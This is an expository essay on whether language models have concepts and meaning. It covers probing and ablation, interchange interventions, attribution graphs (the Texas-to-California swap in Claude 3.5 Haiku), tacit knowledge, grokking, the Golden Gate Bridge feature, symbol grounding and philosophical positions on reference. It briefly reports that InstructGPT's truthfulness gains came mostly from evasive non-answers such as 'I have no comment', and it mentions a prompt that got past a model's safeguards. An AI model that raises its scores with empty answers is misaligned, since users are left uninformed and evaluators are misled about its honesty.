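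The last test used ablation to remove the layout information that the detector read. Daxes, surps and slups differ only in layout, so without that information the classifier should have chosen among them at random, but its accuracy stayed far above chance. It seems to have used something other than what the detector read, just as the model in the example with Tom uses the third number rather than the first.

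But the removal may have been incomplete. The method is meant to repeatedly find and remove the direction that best separates the layouts. The reported results are from a single round, so any layout information in another direction would survive. Further rounds made the classifier worse at everything, including shape and edge. Lovering and Pavlick conclude that the problem could be with the networks or the removal method. They also did not train the pretrained networks any further, and the "behaviour" they tested came from a classifier they had added, so the test couldn't show what those networks used for their original tasks.

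Lovering and Pavlick also considered whether a network might assemble the parts into a class over several layers. On average, the parts did become readable in earlier layers than the class. But if the network built the class from the parts, mistakes about the parts should match mistakes about the class. When a detector mistook an oval for a rectangle, the classifier should have named the class with rectangles. For most networks, the mistakes matched well only in the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick call this inconclusive, because the detector and the classifier would also disagree if both were guessing.

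They suggested newer interventions, including Meng and colleagues' method, as replacements for the ablation. Another is distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe in detail. It looks for directions by their effect on the output, whereas a probe looks for directions that are easy to read. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the network might follow, such as "work out the layout, then combine it with shape and edge". She then runs the network on two inputs and swaps part of their activations:

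z = Wh, then replace the first k numbers of z with those from the other run, then h′ = W⁻¹z

W is a matrix that rotates the activations. Training adjusts W until the swap changes the network's output the same way it would change the algorithm's. If the part taken from a vertical rectangle encodes only layout, putting it into the run for a dax should make the network name the class of clean vertical ovals. This is a stricter test than ablation, where the only prediction is that accuracy will fall. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

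### Swapping Texas for California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment that swaps an intermediate step in a language model. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised a link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

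To look for the intermediate step, they trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million features, which are easier to read than the original units. They traced which features raised or lowered others, drew the result as an "attribution graph", and grouped features with related meanings by hand. Its main route ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", with help from "capital" features. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself:

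1. They ran Haiku on the Dallas prompt and identified the group of "Texas" features.
2. They ran it on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The answer was "Sacramento", and a group of "California" features was active where the "Texas" group had been.
3. They returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones.
4. They let Haiku finish its computation. It now answered "Sacramento".

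The prompt still contained "Dallas" and never mentioned California, so a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" can't explain the new answer. The model combined the inserted representation of California with the request for a capital, rather than just producing a word associated with California, such as "Los Angeles".

Other changes also had limited and sensible effects. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those that favour naming a capital, and Haiku then named other state capitals. When the features for naming a capital were suppressed, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. The researchers chose the feature groups and their labels before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

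They also found that, besides the two-step path, "Dallas" makes "Austin" more likely through a more direct shortcut. A stored association and a chain of steps can therefore both contribute to the same answer, so "does the model retrieve or compose?" is a poor question to ask about a single output. Inserting the features of a place that isn't a US state could also change the answer, but sometimes only when they were inserted more strongly.

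Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to publish. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) covered more cases in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They wrote 100 questions of this type for Gemma-2-2B, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. GPT-5 mini grouped the features, which people had previously done by hand. It found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 graphs, and in two of the others it missed features that were present.

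Patel and colleagues then changed the strength of these groups. Setting them to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it. The doubling is better evidence, because suppressing almost any active feature might disturb an answer. Doubling also helped on questions Gemma had got wrong, which suggests that the right state was sometimes present but had too little effect on the answer.

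The intermediate step isn't always the place to intervene. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, tried to change the answer from each of the other 49 states' capitals to Austin. Depending on the swap, they had to change the group of features for the city, the state, the capital, or some combination of these.

### How a definition differs from a chain of facts

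The Dallas experiments are good evidence of one kind of composition. The model retrieves one fact and uses its result to retrieve another:

capital(state(Dallas)) = capital(Texas) = Austin

A definition has a different structure:

bachelor(Tom) = unmarried(Tom) and man(Tom)

Neither condition supplies the input to the other, and if either fails, the answer is "no".

The second half of the Dallas computation comes closer to this, because Austin is the word that fits both "Texas" and "capital". But a model can find that word without checking that both conditions hold. For example, if each group of features added 2 points to every word that fits it, Austin would get 4 points and Houston and Sacramento would get 2 each, so the model would answer Austin. If Austin were removed from the list, Houston and Sacramento would tie for first place and the model would name one of them, although neither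 is the capital of Texas.

To apply a definition, a model has to reject a case that doesn't meet it, even when no other case fits better. If "unmarried" and "man" each add 2 points toward "bachelor", the model needs a threshold between 2 and 4 to reject a married man, who scores 2. Swapping Texas for California can't show whether a model has such a threshold. A researcher would have to change one condition at a time and see whether the answer changes from "yes" to "no".

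### One state behind many inferences

Even that would test only a single answer. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) offers a criterion that covers many answers, drawn from the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of tacit knowledge. Davies placed tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program with explicit knowledge looks up the rule in a database. A system that merely conforms to the rule gives the right outputs, whatever happens inside it. A system with tacit knowledge has no written rule, but has an internal structure that produces all the behaviour the rule describes.

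Budding compares two networks that both answer "Paris" to several differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is. In one, every question passes through the same internal mechanism, which Davies calls a causal common factor, so changing that mechanism changes all the answers about the tower. The other has memorised each question and answer separately, so changing one memorised pair changes only one answer. In both cases, answers about the Brandenburg Gate should stay the same. This gives Budding a reply to Quine, who asked in 1970 how anyone could tell which of several sets of rules guides a speaker if they all fit what she says. Two sets of rules that fit the same answers may predict different results from an intervention.

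Davies thought neural networks couldn't meet his conditions. He required inputs with the same meaning to share an identical internal property that sends them to the same mechanism, but a network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that similar activations are enough. As evidence that some models use common factors, she cites Meng and colleagues' edits, which usually carried over to rephrased prompts and left most other facts unchanged.

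Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary. "Compelling" seems too strong, given the edit that affected "toothache" but not "tooth pain". That result doesn't refute her view, because she allows that an edit may miss the common factor or that the factor may be spread over several layers. But then tacit knowledge is compatible with both successful and failed edits, so edits of this kind can't settle whether a model has it.

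Rephrasings are also an easy test because they all express one fact, whereas a definition supports inferences to different conclusions. If the model uses "unmarried" as part of "bachelor", one internal state should help explain its inferences that Tom has no spouse, that he could marry without a divorce, and that the word "bachelor" applies to him. A second state, for "man", should explain another set of inferences.

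Meeting this criterion might not be enough to have a concept. Budding reports an objection, which goes back to the philosopher Gareth Evans, that people use tacit knowledge only in particular activities, such as forming sentences, whereas they can use a belief almost anywhere. A speaker can also follow a grammar rule without having the concepts needed to state it. How widely a state's effects spread therefore matters in itself, and an experiment can measure it.

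### An illustration with "bachelor"

The following experiment and its answers are invented for illustration. A researcher gives a model this text: "Tom is a bachelor. He lives in Leeds with his sister Ana, who is unmarried." She has already found the part of the activations that seems to carry marital status, using examples with other people and other words, such as "single" and "married". She takes that part from a run in which Tom is a husband and inserts it where the model processes "bachelor". Then she asks six questions, each in a separate run.

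| Question | Before the change | After, if one state does the work | After, if the model has separate associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Tom have a spouse? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would Tom need a divorce before he could marry? | No | Yes | No |
| Is Tom a bachelor? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Is Tom a man? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is Ana married? | No | No | No |
| Does Tom live in Leeds? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

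If the model uses a single state for the concept, the first three answers should change and the last three should stay the same. The last column shows the result if the researcher has changed only the link between "bachelor" and one question about spouses. If all six answers changed, she would probably have damaged the model. A change that only made the model more likely to answer "yes" would not produce the predicted answer to the question about Ana.

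The answer to the third question is harder to interpret because the model may still copy "bachelor" from the text without using Tom's marital status. The researcher can avoid this by using a text that describes Tom as "an unmarried man" and never contains the word "bachelor". Changing the model's representation of his marital status should then turn its answer to "Is Tom a bachelor?" from "yes" to "no". Changing its representation of his sex should do the same, but it should not affect the answer to the question about a divorce. In effect, these changes create near misses inside the model and test whether each condition is necessary. To test whether the conditions are sufficient, she can start with "a married man", insert the unmarried state and see whether the model now answers that he is a bachelor.

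A similar test works for "brask", where the model can't rely on remembered uses. Changing "empty" to "full" for a locked wooden box should stop the model from calling it a brask and change its answer about whether anything would spill out if the box broke open. Its answer about whether the box would burn should stay the same.

### When a mapping does the work itself

To make such a swap, the researcher needs a mapping that finds marital status in the activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be as complicated as she likes, she can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

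The proof's most important assumptions are that no layer loses information about the input, and that each layer has some activation that can lead to each possible output. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then recover the whole input from the activations, run the algorithm, and set the activations so that the network gives the required answer. The algorithm would be in the mapping rather than the network. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed a similar problem with large probes.

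The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train some. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm determines the order in which the names appear, then uses that order to choose one. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million weights, never learned the task, yet a flexible mapping could still align them with the algorithm. In untrained models with random weights, the mapping matched the algorithm perfectly on sentences outside the mapping's training data.

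Flexible mappings didn't succeed in every experiment. In one, a small network decided whether two pairs of inputs were alike. Sutter and colleagues tried to match the network to an algorithm that begins by copying the first input, but accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of mapping. They think the flexible mapping was still too small.

Simple mappings did distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, a linear mapping came close to a perfect match only after full training. But some research suggests that models don't store everything in a form that a linear mapping can find. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a simple mapping may miss what a model does, while a complex one may make the model appear to do something it doesn't.

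A researcher studying "bachelor" could at least fix a simple mapping in advance, test it on words not used to find it, and repeat the procedure on a model with random weights. If the random model's answers about spouses and divorces changed in the same pattern, the researcher would have learned nothing about the trained model from the experiment.

### Claims that go beyond the intervention

A successful swap supports a narrower claim than researchers often make. Joshi and colleagues sort claims with a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

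- Association: a probe predicts from the activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that refusal is readable there, but not that the model computes it there.
- Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt.
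- Counterfactual: for one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a particular change would have made it refuse. Even if this is true, it needn't hold for other prompts.

They argue that many papers have evidence for one rung but make claims that belong on a higher one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, a 2026 position paper, similarly objects to papers that report a good score on some measure of fit instead of stating the assumptions under which their causal claims would follow.

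Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. A researcher can change a model's activations, run it again on the same text, and observe the effect on its answer. But she can't observe whether she changed only the model's representation of Tom's marital status.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so no method could separate them. Similarly, the part that the researcher swaps may represent Tom's living arrangements as well as his marital status, a confusion that can also mislead a probe for "unmarried". In both cases, she can use texts in which marital status and living arrangements vary independently. She can also add a seventh question about who else is at home.

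## What behaviour and internal evidence can each prove

Suppose a model passes every test for "brask", and a researcher finds activations that seem to represent "wooden", "locked" and "empty". A sceptic can still object that the answers came from something cruder than a concept, or that the researcher mislabelled the activations. Higher scores don't answer either objection, because both are about how to interpret the results.

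### The machine with a giant table

Block's imaginary machine is a counterexample to the Turing test, which counts a machine as intelligent if judges can't tell its conversation from a person's. The machine would pass just by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. If it doesn't understand anything, behaving exactly like someone who understands isn't enough for understanding. The general reason, given in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (Titus, 2024), is that almost any pattern of behaviour can come from several different internal structures.

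Nobody could build the lookup table for real conversation. Even if only two words could sensibly come next at each point, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different exchanges of 100 words. The training text of MiniMax-M2 had about 3 × 10¹³ tokens. Nobody has written most of the replies a model might need, so it can't rely on finding them ready-made.

Researchers can also control what a model trains on, so they know what a table could contain. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment with models that trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were next to each other. The models still followed agreement rules in new sentences with many words between subject and verb. They couldn't have copied this from stored sentences of the same kind, because the training text had none.

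None of this defeats Block's argument. He needs only the possibility of such a machine to show that intelligence is something other than behaviour. No experiment could count against that possibility, so a critic would have to argue that the machine does understand. The size of the table matters to a different claim, that some real model works by lookup. If a model answers correctly in cases that its training text can't have covered, that is evidence against this second claim.

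A test covers much less than open-ended conversation, so a table could easily hold the answers to a published benchmark. The tester needs new cases, preferably many. Suppose she has 100 ways to say that a box is wooden and 100 ways to say that it isn't, and the same for "locked" and "empty". She can then write 200 × 200 × 200 = 8 million descriptions. A table of whole descriptions would need 8 million entries, but a system that checks each condition separately needs only 600 phrases and a rule for combining them.

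In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) relies on this kind of saving in memory when he argues that language models are too small to memorise their training text and have to guess, and that "such guessing requires semantics". But a model that ignores "empty" needs only 400 phrases, which takes even less memory, and it still gets seven of the eight kinds of box right. Limited memory rules out the full table, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses the right rule.

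In one of Søgaard's own examples, two models both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", but one relies on a link between slamming and doors and the other on a link between Benny and doors. A tester might distinguish them with a sentence in which Ana slams something, if she thinks to try it. Otherwise she would have to examine the models' internals.

### A network that stopped relying on memory

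Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe how researchers watched a network move from memorising answers to using a rule. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition in which totals start again from 0 at 113, much as the hours on a clock start again at 12. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, so the answer is 126 − 113 = 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums, few enough to memorise.

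The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. This happened only when training also penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

The researchers then worked out what the network was doing. It treats each number as a rotation around a circle, with 113 as a full turn. The number 55 is a rotation of about 175.2° and 71 is a rotation of about 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, and 41.4° is the rotation for 13. The network does this with the sines and cosines of the angles, using formulas such as

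cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

where α and β are the rotations for the two numbers.

At various points in training, the researchers switched off the part of the network that carries out the rotation method, to see how well the memorised answers did alone. They also switched off everything else, to test the rotation method alone. The method formed before the network reached near-perfect accuracy on new sums, which happened as training removed the memorised answers. So for a while, the network contained a general rule that its ordinary answers didn't fully show.

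This conclusion needed both kinds of evidence. The scores on new sums showed that the network had stopped depending on memorised cases, and the analysis of its internals showed what it used instead. But the network was tiny and had a single task with an exact rule. Researchers know much less about what to look for when a large model uses the word "bachelor".

### Why internal methods need behaviour

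In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that methods that examine a model's internals are too fragile to identify states of mind unless researchers also carefully observe behaviour in many contexts. They criticise a common procedure in which researchers list the properties of a belief, find an internal state that has them, and conclude that the state is a belief. One such list requires the state to be mostly accurate, to fit with other states of the same kind, to occur across different topics and to guide what the model writes.

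A probe for truth might instead detect whether experts widely believe a statement, just as a probe for "unmarried" might detect whether a man lives alone. The categories researchers choose also affect what they find. Researchers studying a network trained on moves in the board game Othello failed to find simple directions for "black" and "white" discs. Later researchers found very clear ones for "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player about to move and those of the opponent.

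Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer might accept that her client is innocent, and plan the whole trial on that basis, without believing it. Both states guide what she does and have to fit with her other plans, so both could pass much of the list. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what a person accepts can depend on what is at stake. Telling them apart therefore requires changing the evidence or the stakes and seeing what she does. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes could detect this difference, and say that even designing a suitable set of examples would be a research project.

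They support their case with a 2017 argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Someone who studied only an ostrich feather would be unlikely to discover that flight exists. She has to see birds fly before she can ask how feathers help. In a real case, scientists were studying fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields, using signals that covered the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that prey produces a much narrower signal. Testing with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

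Friedman and Duede's advice about beliefs, desires and intentions also applies to concepts. Before looking for "unmarried" inside a model, a researcher could watch how the model uses "bachelor" in a tax question, a wedding seating plan and a detective story. They also recommend varying the model's instructions, its tools, and how much of the earlier conversation it can access.

Friedman and Duede's objection is stronger against probes than against interventions. When researchers replace "Texas" with "California" in a model's activations, they measure what the model then answers, so behaviour is already part of the evidence. More behavioural evidence won't always settle the question, since a system that merely accepts a claim will behave like one that believes it until somebody changes the right circumstance. Friedman and Duede don't dismiss internal methods, but they deny that these provide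 the largest part of the evidence. An internal measurement would count against their view if it predicted a model's behaviour in untested contexts better than the model's past behaviour did. The addition network is only a partial example, because its researchers already knew exactly what correct behaviour would be.

### One feature for many descriptions

Beckmann and Queloz think internal evidence can show a kind of understanding, if we first say what understanding is. To them, understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing or property. Understanding of the state of the world connects such concepts into facts. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule.

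Their leading example of the conceptual level is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The feature was active for descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", descriptions in other languages, and pictures. Its strongest activations occurred only when the input involved that bridge, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks.

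The feature also affected what the model wrote. When the researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model connects many different inputs to a single internal state that influences its output, which is one of the things a concept does for a person. This connection was missing when an edit changed a model's answer about "toothache" but not about "tooth pain".

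The evidence that the feature unifies descriptions is better than the evidence about how the model uses it. Steering this strong can force a subject into the output even if the model doesn't normally use the feature to work out which bridge a text is about. Suppressing the feature and asking for the name of the orange bridge in San Francisco would be more informative. If the model could no longer name it but could still name the Brooklyn Bridge, the feature would probably be part of how it identifies the Golden Gate Bridge.

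Connecting descriptions is also different from checking whether something meets a definition's conditions. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for transport infrastructure that was active for trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Wormholes resemble tunnels, but a transport planner's definition would leave them out. A feature for "bachelor" might similarly be active for Tom, for a monk, and for a husband who lives like a student. Applying a definition seems closer to principled understanding. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of that is the addition network.

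They add that cruder mechanisms operate alongside these features. The same model may recite memorised text, continue a common sequence of words, or exploit a shallow correlation. The Othello network seems to have used both kinds of mechanism. When researchers changed its internal record of a disc, it proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board, so it was using the record. Towards the end of a game, though, it appeared to rely on the record less. Nanda and colleagues suggested that a shortcut was enough once few squares were empty. A language model might likewise use a unified representation of marriage to answer one question and a stock phrase to answer the next.

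This makes the view more plausible but harder to test, because its defenders can blame any failure on one of the cruder mechanisms. Researchers therefore have to test it on one concept and one task at a time. If a model used unconnected features for "bachelor", for "man who never married" and for a story about Tom, that would count against conceptual understanding of BACHELOR. It would also count against it if the model had a shared feature but removing that feature changed no answers about bachelors, provided researchers had checked that the model had no second copy of the information.

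### Meaning or statistics about words

Titus also holds that a system's internal workings matter, but doubts that language models work in the right way. Under her Functioning Criterion, a system understands meanings only if the meanings of its internal states help explain what it does. She leaves open whether understanding requires anything else. Like the tacit-knowledge criterion, hers concerns what causes the behaviour, but it also requires meaning to be part of the explanation.

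Titus proposes a simpler explanation for what models do, the Statistical Hypothesis. People use words meaningfully, so the meanings of words affect which words appear together. A system that tracks only where words appear will therefore produce text that looks meaningful. She argues that this explanation should be the default, because everyone agrees that models track such patterns and it requires no further assumptions.

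Her main example is the Linda problem, devised by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. Linda is a single, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017, Bhatia showed that three systems that give each word a fixed list of numbers produce the same pattern. In these systems, the numbers for Linda's description were closer to those for "feminist bank teller" than to those for "bank teller".

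Bhatia took this as evidence that people may make such judgements in a similar way. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's tend to occur near the word "feminist", which is enough to explain the result even if the systems don't represent what a feminist is. Any comparison that relies on agreement with people needs caution, because a system can reproduce even a human mistake for a different reason.

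Titus is equally cautious about improvements from further training. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored about twice as well as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, but nearly all of the gain came from replacing false answers with uninformative ones such as "I have no comment". A model could learn to do that without becoming more sensitive to what the questions mean.

Titus says she would change her mind if a model behaved in ways that statistics about words can't plausibly explain, or if there were evidence that its internal workings respond to meaning. She considers causal experiments a promising way to get the second kind of evidence. Researchers would have to show both that a model's activations match an algorithm with variables such as "married" and "man", and that this algorithm explains the model better than one whose variables are patterns of word use. Titus examined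 an experiment of this kind on BERT and found it inconclusive, partly because the researchers had trained that version of BERT on examples labelled for the structure they were looking for.

Titus's paper covers models up to the first version of ChatGPT. Later experiments have gone further, such as one that replaced "Texas" features with "California" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Titus could still ask whether the "California" features stand for the state or summarise how people use the word.

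A tester can try to separate the two explanations with texts for which they predict different answers. Suppose one page describes a wedding photographer who spends every Saturday among brides, rings and vows but has never married. Another describes a man on an oil rig who sleeps in a single bunk, eats from tins and phones his wife on Sundays. Most of the words on the photographer's page are associated with marriage, and most on the other page with bachelor life. A model that correctly identifies the photographer as the bachelor isn't just adding up associations between words.

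Titus could reply that more complicated statistics, including statistics about how "never married" affects the rest of a text, would give the right answer. But if the statistics have to keep track of who is married to whom, it's hard to say how they differ from a representation of marriage. Her definition doesn't distinguish the two, because it includes the probability that a given word comes next, which every language model computes whatever else it does. The Statistical Hypothesis is a real alternative only if its supporters say which patterns a model may use and which would count as sensitivity to meaning.

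### Definitions that lead to more words

A dictionary explains each word with other words, which have entries of their own. Here is a small dictionary that doesn't define "man" or "woman":

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| bachelor | unmarried man |
| unmarried | not married |
| married | with a spouse |
| spouse | husband or wife |
| husband | married man |
| wife | married woman |

Someone who knows only what men and women are can't learn any of the other words from the dictionary. To understand "bachelor" she needs "married", which leads to "spouse", then to "husband" and "wife", and then back to "married". If she learns "married" in some other way, perhaps by meeting couples and attending weddings, she can work out the rest. Three words learned outside the dictionary ("man", "woman" and "married") are enough to explain the other five, but no two words would be.

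The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and his colleagues have looked for such starting sets in real dictionaries. Harnad calls them minimal grounding sets in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*. They can contain as few as 1,000 content words (such as nouns and verbs, but not "the" or "of"), drawn from the words children learn earliest. Anyone who knows what these words refer to could in principle learn every other word in the dictionary from definitions alone.

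Harnad argues that people learn their first words by acting on things. They try to do the right thing with the right kind of thing, get feedback, and gradually learn to detect the features that matter. He calls this direct grounding. They can then learn more words from definitions, which is indirect grounding. For example, someone who already knows boxes, wood and locks can learn "brask" from its definition. On Harnad's view, language models can't do either, and giving them pictures isn't enough because a learner also has to act. He thinks they only exploit patterns in text written by people whose words were already grounded.

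A person could still learn what "brask" means from a model, just as she could from a printed dictionary, because only the learner needs to have grounded the words in the definition.

The figure of 1,000 words describes how dictionaries are organised. It shows how few words need a source of meaning other than a definition, but not that the source has to be bodily experience. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, accepts the same point about dictionaries but draws a different conclusion. Following the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, he says that speakers can define most words but must take a few as given, just as mathematicians prove most statements from others but must take some as axioms. To use "justice" correctly, he argues, a model only has to master the word's relations to others such as "fairness", "law" and "crime".

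Piantadosi and Hill (2022) made a related argument. According to Søgaard, they hold that language models learn how expressions relate to one another but not what they refer to. They point out that many meaningful terms don't refer to anything we can identify, so reference can't be essential to every meaning. No perpetual motion machine exists, for example, but people know what would count as one and can explain why nobody will build one.

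Harnad can accept this example because "machine" and "motion" refer to familiar things, so someone who has grounded those words can build the new concept from them. Words such as "prime" and "or" are better examples for the inferentialist. If someone can already prove that 91 isn't prime and find the primes on either side of it, it's hard to say what handling objects would add. It's easier to see what someone would miss about "wooden" or "sour" without experience of wood or sour things.

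Harnad's view is difficult to test with text, because he regards good verbal performance by a language model as a form of cheating. A better test could be to have a model trained only on text control a robot. If the robot could sort wooden boxes from metal ones without further learning, that would count against his claim that grounding must come from trial and error. The inferentialist reply would be weaker if text-only models kept failing on one kind of concept, however well they used the words for it. In the odd-one-out task, most of LLaMA3-70B's failures involved colour and texture, which is some evidence that relations among words don't fully capture those concepts.

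Titus argues that adding images may not fill the gaps, because it gives a model more statistics without necessarily making it respond to the things pictured. A photograph of a banknote can share the note's shape, but a banknote photographed at an angle often looks like a trapezium, and a model needs only whatever patterns of pixels go with the caption.

### Five positions on meaning

Søgaard classifies these disagreements by asking whether a language model grasps relations between expressions, whether its words refer to things because of its internal structure, whether they refer because of its connections to people and texts, and whether only chatbots, which have learned from human feedback, have that last kind of reference. The yes-or-no answers give 16 combinations (12 without the contradictory ones), and Søgaard finds defenders for only five. The last column of the table is based partly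 on his tests for deciding between neighbouring positions.

| Position | What it grants a language model | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | Patterns in the order of words | The model has learned a broad network of relations between concepts |
| Inference only | Relations between expressions, without reference | The network matches independent representations of things, and the model's success depends on the match |
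| Reference through structure | Inference, and reference because its internal structure resembles the world's | Its words refer although it has no such structure |
| Reference through history | Inference, and reference because its words come from people who used them to refer | Two models with the same history differ in what their words refer to |
| Reference for chatbots only | Inference, with reference only after human feedback | A model without such feedback has words that refer |

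The philosopher John Searle is the best-known defender of the syntax-only position, and Piantadosi and Hill defend the inference-only position. Søgaard lists Titus with Searle, but suspects that people in this group mean that models have inference without reference. That doesn't fit Titus, who denies that there is good evidence that models are sensitive to any semantic relationships, including those between words. Harnad is also hard to place, because he denies that models have reference but says little about inference. Beckmann and Queloz's view is closest to reference through structure.

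Søgaard's standard for inference is low. He requires a "world model", by which he means a broad network of concepts with relations that people can interpret, and he accepts that a database such as WordNet can be one. By this standard, a program that only looks words up in WordNet might qualify, although it couldn't work out whether Tom is a bachelor after his wedding. Holism has a similar difficulty, since a network of related words doesn't by itself apply any of them. The network would be evidence of a concept only if it guided the model's answers about new cases.

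To argue that language models learn reference, Søgaard points out that researchers can match word lists from different languages without any translated examples. Words are arranged similarly enough in the two languages for a program to pair them and produce a bilingual dictionary. He argues that this wouldn't be possible if models had learned only inference. But if "bachelor" and its French equivalent support the same inferences, a program might match them on that basis alone. Matching word lists to lists that another network has computed from images is better evidence, because it connects words to something other than words. Søgaard calls this weak reference, since it links words only to a representation of the world.

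In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to the idea that structure can fix reference, because a pattern of relations can fit too many things. If we know only that three items stand in a row, any three objects will fit once we choose a suitable order. Søgaard replies that we can't freely choose the relations in a model. The distances between its words are fixed, and some correspond to recognisable relations such as distance in time or space.

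He prefers a sixth position, that both structure and history can give words reference. Colour words may depend more on structure, and proper names more on history. This view is plausible, but evidence for only one source would hardly count against it, because it accepts reference from either.

Søgaard argues against the view that chatbots are the only language models whose words refer. He imagines a model already so good at conversation that training it on human feedback changes none of its weights. If one copy goes through that training and another doesn't, the view implies that only the first copy's words refer, even though the two are identical. Søgaard finds this absurd, especially once people start sharing both copies online. Someone who thinks that history matters needn't agree, because one of two physically identical banknotes can be counterfeit if a forger printed it. The copies can't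 differ in application, however. Given the same description of a box and the same settings, they compute the same activations and the same probabilities for every answer, whatever their words refer to.
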